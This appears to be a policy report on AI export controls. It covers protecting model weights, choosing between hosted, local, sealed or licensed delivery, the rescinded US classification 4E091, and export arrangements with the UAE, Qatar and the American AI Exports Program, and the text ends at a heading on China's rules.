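# Selling AI systems abroad: protecting model weights, controlling remote access and overseeing use after the sale

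## How selling an AI system differs from selling equipment

Exporting an AI system means supplying the system, or the use of it, to a buyer in another country. Companies sell these systems to foreign firms, ministries and armed forces, while governments supply them to allies or decide which private sales may go ahead. Many states require a licence to export weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and set conditions on who may hold them and for what purpose. These rules were developed for machines, materials and munitions, but an AI system is mostly software, which a seller can supply without sending anything through customs.

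### Basic terms

Many of the AI systems now on sale are built on a large language model or a similar program that acquired its abilities by training on a very large body of data. The results of that training are stored in the model's weights, which are numbers in a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses the term for all the parameters a model learns. Running a model, or inference, means loading the file onto suitable chips and computing answers to requests. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model and fine-tune it.

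A seller can hand over the model weights, or keep them and sell hosted access, where the buyer sends requests over a network and receives answers. Compute rental is a different business, in which customers use the seller's chips over a network to train or run models of their own choosing. Some developers publish open weights, which anyone may download. Control after the sale is then hardly an issue because, as RAND points out, nobody gains by guarding particular copies of a public model.

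### A traditional controlled sale

Suppose a manufacturer has an order for forty thermal-imaging cameras from a foreign border police force. The manufacturer first classifies the cameras. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to establish whether the item falls under the Export Administration Regulations and, if it does, to find its entry on the Commerce Control List. The entry depends on the item's characteristics and use. Goods that match no entry still fall under general controls, though they often need no licence.

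The exporter then works out whether the sale needs a licence. It checks a list of general prohibitions, looks up the item's entry against the destination in a country chart, and screens the buyer against government lists. An exporter must also apply for a licence if it knows that otherwise exempt goods will serve a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme in certain named countries. If the sale needs a licence and no exception covers it, the exporter applies for one.

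Before deciding whether to allow an export of arms or other sensitive goods, the exporting state will usually want an end-user certificate, an official document in which the buyer's government identifies the final user. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Domit, Stohl and colleagues, 2025) compared the certificate templates that regional bodies and treaty members recommend. It found that they broadly agree on including the exporter, the final user, a description of the goods, their quantity or value, and their declared use. The West African bloc ECOWAS also asks for every serial number. The buyer commonly promises to keep to the declared use, to leave the goods where they are, and not to re-export them without written consent.

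After shipment, the authorities in the buyer's country can issue a delivery verification certificate, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes as confirmation that the authorised shipment reached the end user. Some exporting states also send inspectors later. The relationship continues through spare parts, repairs and further orders. Domit and colleagues observe that cooperation after delivery can build confidence and keep further deliveries possible, which gives a buyer who wants them a reason to cooperate.

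The paperwork in this sequence can be unreliable. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, examined 75 end-user documents in 2019. Only 35 clearly named an exporting company and only 14 gave the exporter's full address and details, as Domit and colleagues report. All 75 came from investigations of arms that had already been diverted, so they illustrate how certificates fail but are weak evidence of how often. Most EU countries include end-user certificates in their export licences, but few verify after delivery that buyers keep to them, according to the Brussels research group GRIP (2021).

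What props up the paper is the nature of the goods. Four facts do most of the work:

- The item can be counted. An inspector who finds thirty-six cameras out of forty knows that four are missing.
- It crosses a border at a known moment, so the state can insist on a licence before that moment and a delivery certificate after it.
- Copying it costs nearly as much as making it. A buyer who gives away ten cameras has ten fewer, and needs a factory to replace them.
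- The buyer needs the seller to keep it working.

Even equipment does not always depend on its maker after the sale. A rifle can fire for decades without the maker's help. In *Good Practice Guide on Post-Shipment On-Site Inspections of Military Materiel*, Varisco and Bromley (2022) single out small arms, among other goods, as prone to diversion, which in export control means reaching an unapproved user or use.

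### Which of the four facts survive

| Fact | Weights handed over | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| The item can be counted | Fails | Holds for accounts and requests, not for the people using them |
| It crosses a border at a known moment | Holds for the agreed delivery only | Fails |
| Copying costs nearly as much as making | Fails | Holds while the weights stay secure |
| The buyer needs the seller | Mostly fails | Holds, more strongly than for equipment |

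Model weights differ most from equipment in how little they cost to copy. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying either model requires only storage and a network connection. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

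A trillion parameters is a realistic size. The research organisation Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, at that size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to the investor Tunguz. At 8 bits each, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes and take about 37 minutes to send over the same line.

An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), contrasts chips, which are heavy and come from a handful of producers, with a trained model that anyone can transmit "in seconds without physical footprint". That overstates the speed for a large model, and RAND expects the size of such files to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Sending a terabyte of weights over a line limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than nine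 days. But the limit has to be applied where the file is stored, which after a transfer of weights is usually the buyer's building.

Because weights are easy to copy, inspectors also can't keep track of them by counting. An inspector can confirm that the buyer still has the file, but this doesn't show whether anyone else has a copy. The seller can record the date of the agreed delivery, but later copies may leave at any time over an ordinary network connection or on a portable drive. Weights also don't wear out, so a buyer with working chips can run the same version indefinitely. The seller's remaining leverage is offering newer versions and technical help.

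Export controls already cover software and technical knowledge as well as hardware. SIPRI (2018) noted that, unlike other controlled items, software and knowledge can be transferred without a physical shipment, either electronically or even through speech. In a later study of missile technology, SIPRI (2024) called controlling such transfers a known challenge. The problem is more serious for model weights, because anyone who obtains them has the finished product and needs only the means to run it, whereas the drawings of a missile part still leave the recipient to make the part.

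Under hosted access, the file stays with the seller, so the buyer cannot copy it without stealing it. A customer can train its own model on the answers it receives, a process called distillation, but that takes work and produces an imitation. There is also no shipment to license. Requests and answers cross the border throughout the contract, and governments disagree about the legal status of this exchange. A SIPRI analysis of surveillance tools sold this way found that states differ in how they apply export controls to software that a customer uses on a server and never downloads, according to WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025).

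The seller can count accounts and requests but cannot always tell who is behind an account. In June 2026, the US government instructed the American developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, and the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later. A camera maker could not have stopped its customers' cameras overnight, but it would have known which country it had shipped them to.

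Compute rental resembles hosted access in most of these respects. The chips stay in the data centre, and the owner can count them and cut off a customer's access. But the customer runs its own model, so the owner may know how many chips it has rented out and for how long without knowing what they are computing.

### What still limits the holder of a copy

According to RAND, someone with a copy of a model's weights still needs chips for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The architecture is a weak barrier because it is a small amount of information and the holder may be able to infer it from the weights.

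Chips are a firmer constraint on anyone holding a copied model. The weights in the example above fill 1 terabyte, so loading them takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving a large number of users takes many more, and the holder has to compete for them. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens, the word-fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. The shortage limits the volume of use. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or under $5 for about 750,000 words. A ministry that wants to give every official access to a copied model would have trouble getting enough chips, but a small team that wants it for one operation may not.

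Skilled staff matter more for improving a model than for running it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights can sit as one file on a guarded server, but the techniques behind them are spread across code, documents and the minds of researchers. Someone with only the file therefore lacks much of what they would need to build a successor, although the paper warns that weights can reveal some of those techniques. Competent engineers can run a model someone else trained. Epoch AI, for example, sometimes tests open-weight models through Fireworks and Together, hosting companies that did not develop them. Those companies work from files that the developers meant others to use, and a thief might have a harder time.

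Another difference is how AI systems age. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the strongest open model available and found the latest date at which the world's best model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the one it is catching. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues later judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts through several steps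 on its own) that had lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

The price of stolen model weights should fall quickly, because someone who buys a leading model's weights today can expect to download something comparable for free within months. The reward for taking the risk should fall with it. Rivals' training costs also fall. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

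A stolen model can stay dangerous after its price has fallen. If it can find exploitable flaws in software, it can still find them a year after the theft, and its holder can run it without the seller's restrictions or monitoring. A four-month lead over open models is also ample time to break into a network. Once open models reach the same level, the stolen copy adds little to what anyone can obtain, but by then the capability has spread, which is what anyone trying to contain it wanted to prevent. The average lag on general benchmarks is also a poor guide to a system trained for a narrow military task on data that only one government holds, because an open equivalent may never appear.

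### Unauthorised sharing and unauthorised deployment

A buyer can break the terms of a sale through unauthorised sharing, by passing the system to someone the sale did not cover, or through unauthorised deployment, where the system is used in a place, by a user or for a purpose that the sale did not cover. The two often occur together but can occur separately.

A buyer could give the file containing the model's weights to an ally. If the file is subject to US export rules, this would be a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines as shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. The sharing is complete when the ally receives the file, even if it never runs the model. If the ally does run it, that is unauthorised deployment. The buyer still has its own copy, so an inspector who visits the buyer will find nothing missing.

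Suppose that a buyer with hosted access lends its login to an agency in its own country that the contract bars from using the model. No file moves, but the buyer has shared access, and the agency's use is also unauthorised deployment because the agency is not an approved user. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* covers a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. That describes the agency's position well enough, but because the weights are on the seller's servers, it is debatable whether any item is in the country. In practice the seller is better placed here than in the case of the ally, because it may notice a change in the pattern of requests and can close the account.

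The third buyer has a model licensed for civilian work and uses it in a weapons programme. The file may stay on the same machine under the same owner, so this is deployment without sharing. Export law still covers it. Under the BIS definition, a change of end use is enough for an in-country transfer, and SIPRI notes that catch-all controls can apply even to unlisted software if it is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Locks against copying don't prevent this misuse, and checking who holds the file won't reveal it, because the buyer has neither copied the model nor passed it on. To detect it, the seller or its government has to learn what the buyer is doing with the model.

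## Choosing how the system is delivered

Where the model weights are stored and who operates the machines they run on largely determine how much a seller can learn about a buyer's use of the model and whether it can stop that use. Exporters have to decide both early, because the licence, the security work and the contract depend on them.

### Five ways to deliver a model

Suppose a foreign health ministry wants a model that summarises patient records. A seller could offer it any of these arrangements:

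- Hosted access from the seller's country. The ministry sends records over a network to the seller's data centre at home and receives summaries back.
- Local hosting. The seller runs the same service from a data centre that it operates on the buyer's soil.
- Sealed hardware. The seller installs servers in the ministry's own building, with the weights encrypted so that the ministry can use the model but not read the file.
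- Licensed weights. The ministry receives the file, and a contract limits what it may do with it.
- Open weights. The ministry downloads a published file.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the use | Who can stop it | Who can update the model | How a copy could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from the seller's country | Seller | Seller | Seller, or its government | Seller | Theft from the seller; imitation by distillation |
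| Local hosting | Seller, on the buyer's soil | Seller; the host state if it can compel access | Seller; the host state, by closing the site | Seller | The same routes, plus local staff or seizure of the site |
| Sealed hardware | Buyer has the machine but no readable file | Buyer; the seller only if the machine reports back | Buyer; the seller only if the machine needs its approval to keep running | Seller, with the buyer's cooperation | Someone breaks the seal; distillation |
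| Licensed weights | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer; the seller can sue or withhold new versions | Buyer by fine-tuning; the seller by sending new versions | The buyer or its staff copy the file; outsiders steal it |
| Open weights | Anyone | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Anyone | The file is already public |

Confidential computing runs a model in a hardware-protected area. It protects the seller's weights from the ministry when the system is delivered in sealed hardware, and it can also keep the ministry's records hidden from the seller in a hosted service. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends offering it to foreign governments that worry about privacy, because the American operator would still control and monitor how much computing capacity they use. But a seller that knows only the volume of requests has little chance of noticing that a customer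 licensed for medical summaries is using the model for something else.

### What speaks for each arrangement

Hosted access from the seller's country gives the seller one set of buildings to guard and one version of the model to maintain. The seller can correct a fault for every customer on the day it is found. The buyer needs no chips and can start small. However, patient records leave the buyer's country, which data protection law may forbid. The service also depends on a foreign company and a foreign government, and many buyers fear being cut off.

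Local hosting deals with the first of those problems because the records stay in the country, and the host state's courts and regulators have jurisdiction over the company that processes them. According to IFP, only 33 countries had any AI computing capacity on a public cloud in mid-2025, so a local site would be new to most countries. That jurisdiction also puts the seller's weights at risk, since a court order or police raid can give the state access to the machines that hold them.

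A site abroad may also be in a war zone. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service, reports that attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon Web Services' data centre zones in the United Arab Emirates. In September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Still, a large cloud company can survive such a loss more easily than most buyers could. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla told EnterpriseAM that a global company can move work to another data centre fairly easily, while a state running its own machines may have nowhere to move it.

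Some governments may agree to run a system on machines abroad if their own law applies to those machines. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. EnterpriseAM calls this a digital embassy and says no Gulf state has one yet. In an AI sale, a similar arrangement would let a ministry use hardware in a safer country while keeping legal control of its records, but the host country would have to accept activity on its territory that it cannot inspect.

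Sealed hardware suits buyers that cannot send any data outside, such as intelligence services or power grid operators. IFP cites Google's Distributed Cloud as a product that hosts models locally and uses confidential computing to limit users' access to the weights. It recommends small "AI in a box" packages, which can run air-gapped, with no connection to an outside network. It also proposes letting foreign governments test closed American models on their own premises without obtaining the weights, so that they don't have to rely on the seller's claims about performance.

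An air-gapped machine cannot send reports to the seller or receive a shutdown command. The seller can design it to shut down unless someone installs a new authorisation every few months, but then the buyer depends on the seller again, and a hospital or air-defence unit may refuse such a machine. Sellers and buyers have to agree on how long the system may run without a new authorisation. A shorter period gives the seller more control but makes the system less useful in an emergency.

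A buyer that licenses the weights can fine-tune the model on secret data, run it without a connection and keep it if the seller goes bankrupt or the seller's government imposes an embargo. The seller gets paid and can sue for breach of contract. That may be enough protection for a narrow model that would do little harm if others obtained it, or for an older one that open models will soon overtake. But a court cannot retrieve every copy of a model, so a right to damages is poor protection for one that can find exploitable flaws in software.

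Open weights are the cheapest choice for a buyer with its own engineers and chips. Nobody can cut off the buyer's access to the model by closing an account, and the buyer can change hosting companies without changing models. But the buyer has no contract with the developer, so it must pay someone else, or train its own staff, to keep the system working. The developer gains users and perhaps some paid support work.

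A seller whose model would be dangerous if it leaked has good reason to start with hosted access and give up control only where the buyer has a need that hosting cannot meet. A rule that records must stay in the country justifies hosting the model there, but not handing over the weights. A buyer's wish to adapt the model may not justify handing them over either, since the seller can offer fine-tuning as a hosted service. The case for installing a model in the buyer's own building is strongest when the buyer's work must continue while the network is down.

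### How risk grows with the number of sites

Storing model weights at more sites raises the chance that they leak. If each site has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others, one site has about a 10% chance of a leak over five years (1 − 0.98^5). Ten sites have about a 64% chance of at least one leak over the same period (1 − 0.98^50). To bring the risk from ten sites down to that of one, the seller would have to cut the yearly rate at each from 2% to about 0.2%.

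The 2% is an invented rate, so the results illustrate how risk accumulates and are not a forecast for any real seller. The sites would also not be independent, because they would run much of the same software and a single flaw could expose all of them. If half of the 2% came from such a shared flaw and half from local causes, such as a bribed technician, one site would still have about a 10% chance of a leak over five years, but the chance for ten sites would fall from 64% to about 42%.

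The lower figure is not very reassuring, because a flaw that opens ten buildings is worth more to thieves than a flaw that opens only one. They would look harder for it, and the assumed rate would probably rise. Several parties could also get copies at once through a shared flaw.

Hosting requires fewer sites because one data centre can serve customers in many countries. Sealed hardware and licensed weights usually require at least one site per customer, plus another if the customer wants a backup. A seller can reduce the damage from a theft by installing a smaller or older model at customers' sites and keeping its best model at home. An installed model that the seller never updates becomes less worth stealing each year.

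### The case for US-operated cloud

In December 2025 IFP advised the US Commerce Department to count cloud services run by American companies as exports, whether the data centres are in the buyer's country or elsewhere. It said the department should ideally give these services priority over selling chips outright to foreign customers, particularly in countries that are not close American allies.

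IFP makes four arguments for selling cloud services rather than chips. Cloud services can start quickly from existing data centres, while a new one may take years, and they can grow with demand. They also bring in regular payments for computing, software and applications, which makes it harder for a Chinese competitor to displace the American supplier. A buyer of American chips, by contrast, could run Chinese software on them. Finally, the cloud operator can check customers' identities, record broad patterns of use and withdraw access, which IFP thinks a chip seller can no longer do once the hardware has crossed the border.

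The commercial argument will not appeal to every buyer. IFP describes the benefit to the United States as long-term dependence on American infrastructure, but acknowledges elsewhere that most countries want American technology without that dependence. As a compromise, it prefers American-operated data centres inside the buyer's country, with confidential computing for governments that need more privacy. The records would stay in the country, but an American company could still shut the system off.

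The security argument is stronger, although IFP admits that Chinese companies can remotely rent computing power from data centres they could not lawfully equip themselves. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) responds to this problem by restricting chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. IFP also overstates the contrast with chip sales, because its own paper recommends building location checks into chips, which would give the exporter some information after delivery.

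Local hosting makes sense only where there is enough demand to fill a data centre. IFP's example is a one-gigawatt site that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced for Kenya in May 2024. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because too few customers wanted the capacity. IFP suggests serving such markets from data centres in nearby countries or selling small boxes to customers there. Unlike using nearby data centres, selling boxes adds a new site for the weights with every sale.

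### Arrangements in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has tried several ways of combining American technology with local ownership. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, backed by an assurance agreement the companies had negotiated with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaches and enforce them through arbitration in London. Companies selling abroad often have to rely on the buyer's courts, so the right to arbitrate in London made Microsoft's contractual claims more useful, though it could still penalize G42 only after a breach.

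When the partners in Stargate UAE announced the project in May 2025, they said that G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi and that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. EnterpriseAM also lists Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as participants. This arrangement is close to local hosting, except that a local partner owns the site. If OpenAI and Oracle control the machines, OpenAI can control its own weights, but it has to trust or check a building that another company built.

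A US rule of July 2026 then made it easier for G42 to own the machines itself. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out how BIS moved the country into a more favoured export group and gave selected recipients access to advanced chips without a licence. They fall into three sets:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
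- G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence for these chips. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the approved list, and it does not override separate bans on dangerous end uses and users. Other companies can ask BIS to add them, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

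The approval of the eight American companies has no expiry date, but the approval of G42 and Core42 lapses automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status. The rule contains no test for whether a company has become a U.S. company. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that becoming one might mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing shareholders. She thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the status than to restructure the companies for it.

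The exemption covers chips and related items, so it does not determine who will hold the weights of an American model in the UAE. Microsoft can run its own data centre there and keep the weights, while G42 can buy chips and run open weights or its own models without an American model seller. Those chips would also let G42 run a copied model at scale, which weakens one of the practical limits on using such a copy. American companies that send weights to the UAE will need their own contract terms and security measures.

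Washington also gives weight to the operator's nationality in other agreements. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026) sets a limit of 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's newer term for AI.) Qatar's national AI company may have up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. BIS is to monitor the deal's requirements on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks. Under the November rule on remote access, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements. In all these countries, a seller that wants local hosting will often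 find an American-operated site easier to equip.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also promotes whole packages of AI technology abroad. In July 2025, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* describes, the president ordered the Commerce Department to select packages for support such as loans, guarantees and technical help. The department opened applications on 1 April 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), every package had to contain five layers:

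1. AI-optimised hardware
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. Security measures for those models and systems
5. Applications for particular sectors or tasks

Companies applied as standing consortia, each led by an "anchor member" headquartered in the United States. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), Chinese companies could not take part, and applicants had to keep Chinese technology out of the key layers. Americans also had to own and control at least 51% of the company supplying the model. The same condition applies to a company that adapts open weights for the package, so a consortium can build its offer on an open model. A package is presumed to meet the domestic-content requirement for hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American.

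According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the Commerce Department judged proposals on compliance with the programme's rules, potential to advance the president's order, national security (including export controls and end use), and cybersecurity design and standards. Each consortium also had to name a target country or region and identify its foreign competitors there. A proposal had a better chance if American involvement might persuade a buyer to choose American over Chinese technology.

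In July 2026 the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications. The Department of Commerce had planned to check each one for completeness within 14 days and decide within another 60, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates the first selections to 16 November, which was 139 days after applications closed.

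The department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. American trade officials will offer the consortia's packages to foreign governments and companies. Selection brings government support, such as faster review of licence applications, but no export contract. The packages must still comply with export controls.

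Buyers and licensing officials also can't tell much about how a consortium will deliver its model from the fact that it is on the list. The call for proposals covered both products and services and asked applicants to describe their operating model, so a package could be anything from a hosted service to a machine on the buyer's premises. IFP had asked the department to state that US-operated cloud services qualified, because the president's order did not define deployment. Officials therefore have to check each package for details such as where the weights will be and who can withdraw access.

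A second route, due to open on 30 November 2026, is for consortia that form around a particular foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers the deal requires. This could suit a ministry that already has a data centre and wants a model installed there, or one that wants hosted access without hardware. It also partly addresses IFP's objection that large standard packages would exclude smaller customers.

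The programme's effect on exports is hard to judge so soon after the first selections. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The number of consortia does not show whether this is happening. IFP proposes measuring whether data centres open, how much of their capacity customers use and whether those customers renew their contracts, and crediting the programme only for its own contribution.

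### On-premises suppliers outside the United States

When the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, it published the weights under a licence that allowed research and other non-commercial use. Companies that wanted to run the model themselves for commercial purposes had to buy a separate licence. This arrangement can work with customers who expect auditors or courts to examine what software they run, but it does not prevent someone who is prepared to ignore the licence from downloading and using the weights.

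Several Chinese companies sell "all-in-one machines", which combine chips, software and a model in a unit for the customer's premises. IFP reports that many of these machines use open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and that suppliers market the machines as private clouds that keep work encrypted and on site. Zheshang Securities, a Chinese broker, expected sales within China to rise from 150,000 units in 2025 to 720,000 in 2027.

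Exports appear to be much smaller. One machine from Huawei and the Chinese AI company iFlytek is advertised for nearly 70 foreign destinations, but IFP could not establish whether the companies had sold any abroad. Each machine contains 16 chips, so selling one to each of 70 countries would export only 1,120 chips. That would matter little to the global supply of computing power, but 16 chips could be plenty for a single ministry.

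When the machine runs an open-weight model, the buyer could download the same model elsewhere and is paying for hardware, installation and support, so the sale looks much like a sale of ordinary equipment. IFP cites some accounts that Chinese buyers have found these machines hard to expand and have worried about becoming tied to one vendor, so a buyer that owns the machine can still depend on its supplier.

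## Getting a licence to transfer model weights

Local hosting, sealed hardware and licensed weights all put a copy of the model in another country, so the exporter has to find out whether the weights are a controlled item before sending them. In the United States they are now usually not controlled, because on 19 November 2026 BIS removed the entry it had created for model weights, which it had never enforced. China's commerce ministry, by contrast, proposed in October 2026 to require licences to transfer the weights of the country's largest and highest-ranked models, and exporters must already register such transfers.

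An official can't tell by looking at a weights file whether the model summarises patient records or finds flaws in software. The American and Chinese governments therefore chose to classify models by criteria that an exporter can check in its own records or public sources. The main American criterion was the amount of computing used in training. China's draft adds the model's size and its place in public rankings.

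### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created classification 4E091 in January 2025 as part of a wider rule on AI chips and models, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS singled out model weights because they may be much harder for a rival to reproduce than the architecture and supporting code (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, or steps of arithmetic. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach that total. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), the total included later training such as fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the data.

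Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three exclusions:

- Weights that the developer had published
- A closed model built on published weights, if the additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher
- A closed model less powerful than the best published one

For the last exclusion, BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it. The rule, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence under the entry. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. Exporters could ask BIS to confirm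 that a model fell outside the entry.

Mondaq reports that in January 2025 BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria. BIS added the entry to prepare for models it expected soon.

### Who could receive controlled weights

A model that met the test needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presumptively refuse an application if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, which included Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A health ministry in Kenya, for example, would have had little chance of receiving the weights.

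A company from one of the listed countries could receive the weights without an individual licence, even at a site outside those countries, if the site met the security conditions and was not in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A British or American operator could therefore have hosted a controlled model in Kenya for that ministry. The rule favoured local hosting over licensed weights for most of the world.

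The operator had to store the weights at sites that met a high US government standard for cloud security, with an outside assessor confirming compliance every year. It also had to vet staff, guard against insiders and store the weights on devices that no other organisation used. Every interface that gave access to the weights, directly or indirectly, needed a cap on how fast data could leave. If the cap would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed interface.

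A steady leak of roughly half a megabit per second, which is slower than ordinary home broadband, would be enough to transfer the whole 1-terabyte model from the earlier example in six months. Almost any busy service would have fallen under the stricter condition.

The rule also covered weights that no American had made. If a model was trained in a foreign data centre full of chips subject to US export rules, the weights counted as a product of that data centre and were subject to the rules too, as were any versions later fine-tuned or compressed. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that a Chinese company that had trained a controlled model on such chips would have needed an American licence to give it to another Chinese company inside China. It is hard to see how BIS would have detected or stopped that transfer.

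BIS separately warned cloud companies about a red flag, a sign of possible diversion that an exporter is expected to investigate. It applied when a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose headquarters or parent was outside the listed countries. For example, a provider might rent chips in Texas to the American subsidiary of a foreign company, which would train a model there and send the weights home. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that failed to do this risked aiding and abetting a violation if the customer exported the weights without a licence.

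Engineers of many nationalities work with the weights inside the exporting company. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague counts as exporting it, which is known as a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies from the listed countries, so a contractor on a short engagement would not have qualified.

### From non-enforcement to removal

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. As background to that decision, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies.

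The text nevertheless remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to determine whether the announcement itself counted as a rule.

BIS removed 4E091 and its claim over foreign-made weights in its November 2026 rule restricting remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". So there is no record of licence decisions under 4E091 to show whether its threshold was in the right place or its storage conditions were affordable.

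### American powers over weights that remain

The US export control list no longer has a dedicated entry for the weights of closed models. A company sending these weights from the United States to a foreign ministry must still follow the general controls on unlisted items, which include screening the buyer and getting a licence for known weapons uses. A model built for a specific military or technical purpose may also fall under an entry for that purpose.

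BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes BIS doing this to Anthropic in June 2026. The November rule contains a new provision for such letters, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026). An exporter whose file matches no control list entry could therefore come to need a licence with little warning and no published threshold to plan around.

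Chip controls indirectly affect some transfers of model weights. Under the November rule, a supplier may need a licence to send chips to a data centre if one of the centre's customers trains models for a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, or provides models to such a company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule obliges suppliers to look more closely at customers. The rule also gives the data centre a reason to ask where its customers' models go, even when transferring the weights needs no licence.

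### China's Announcement 48

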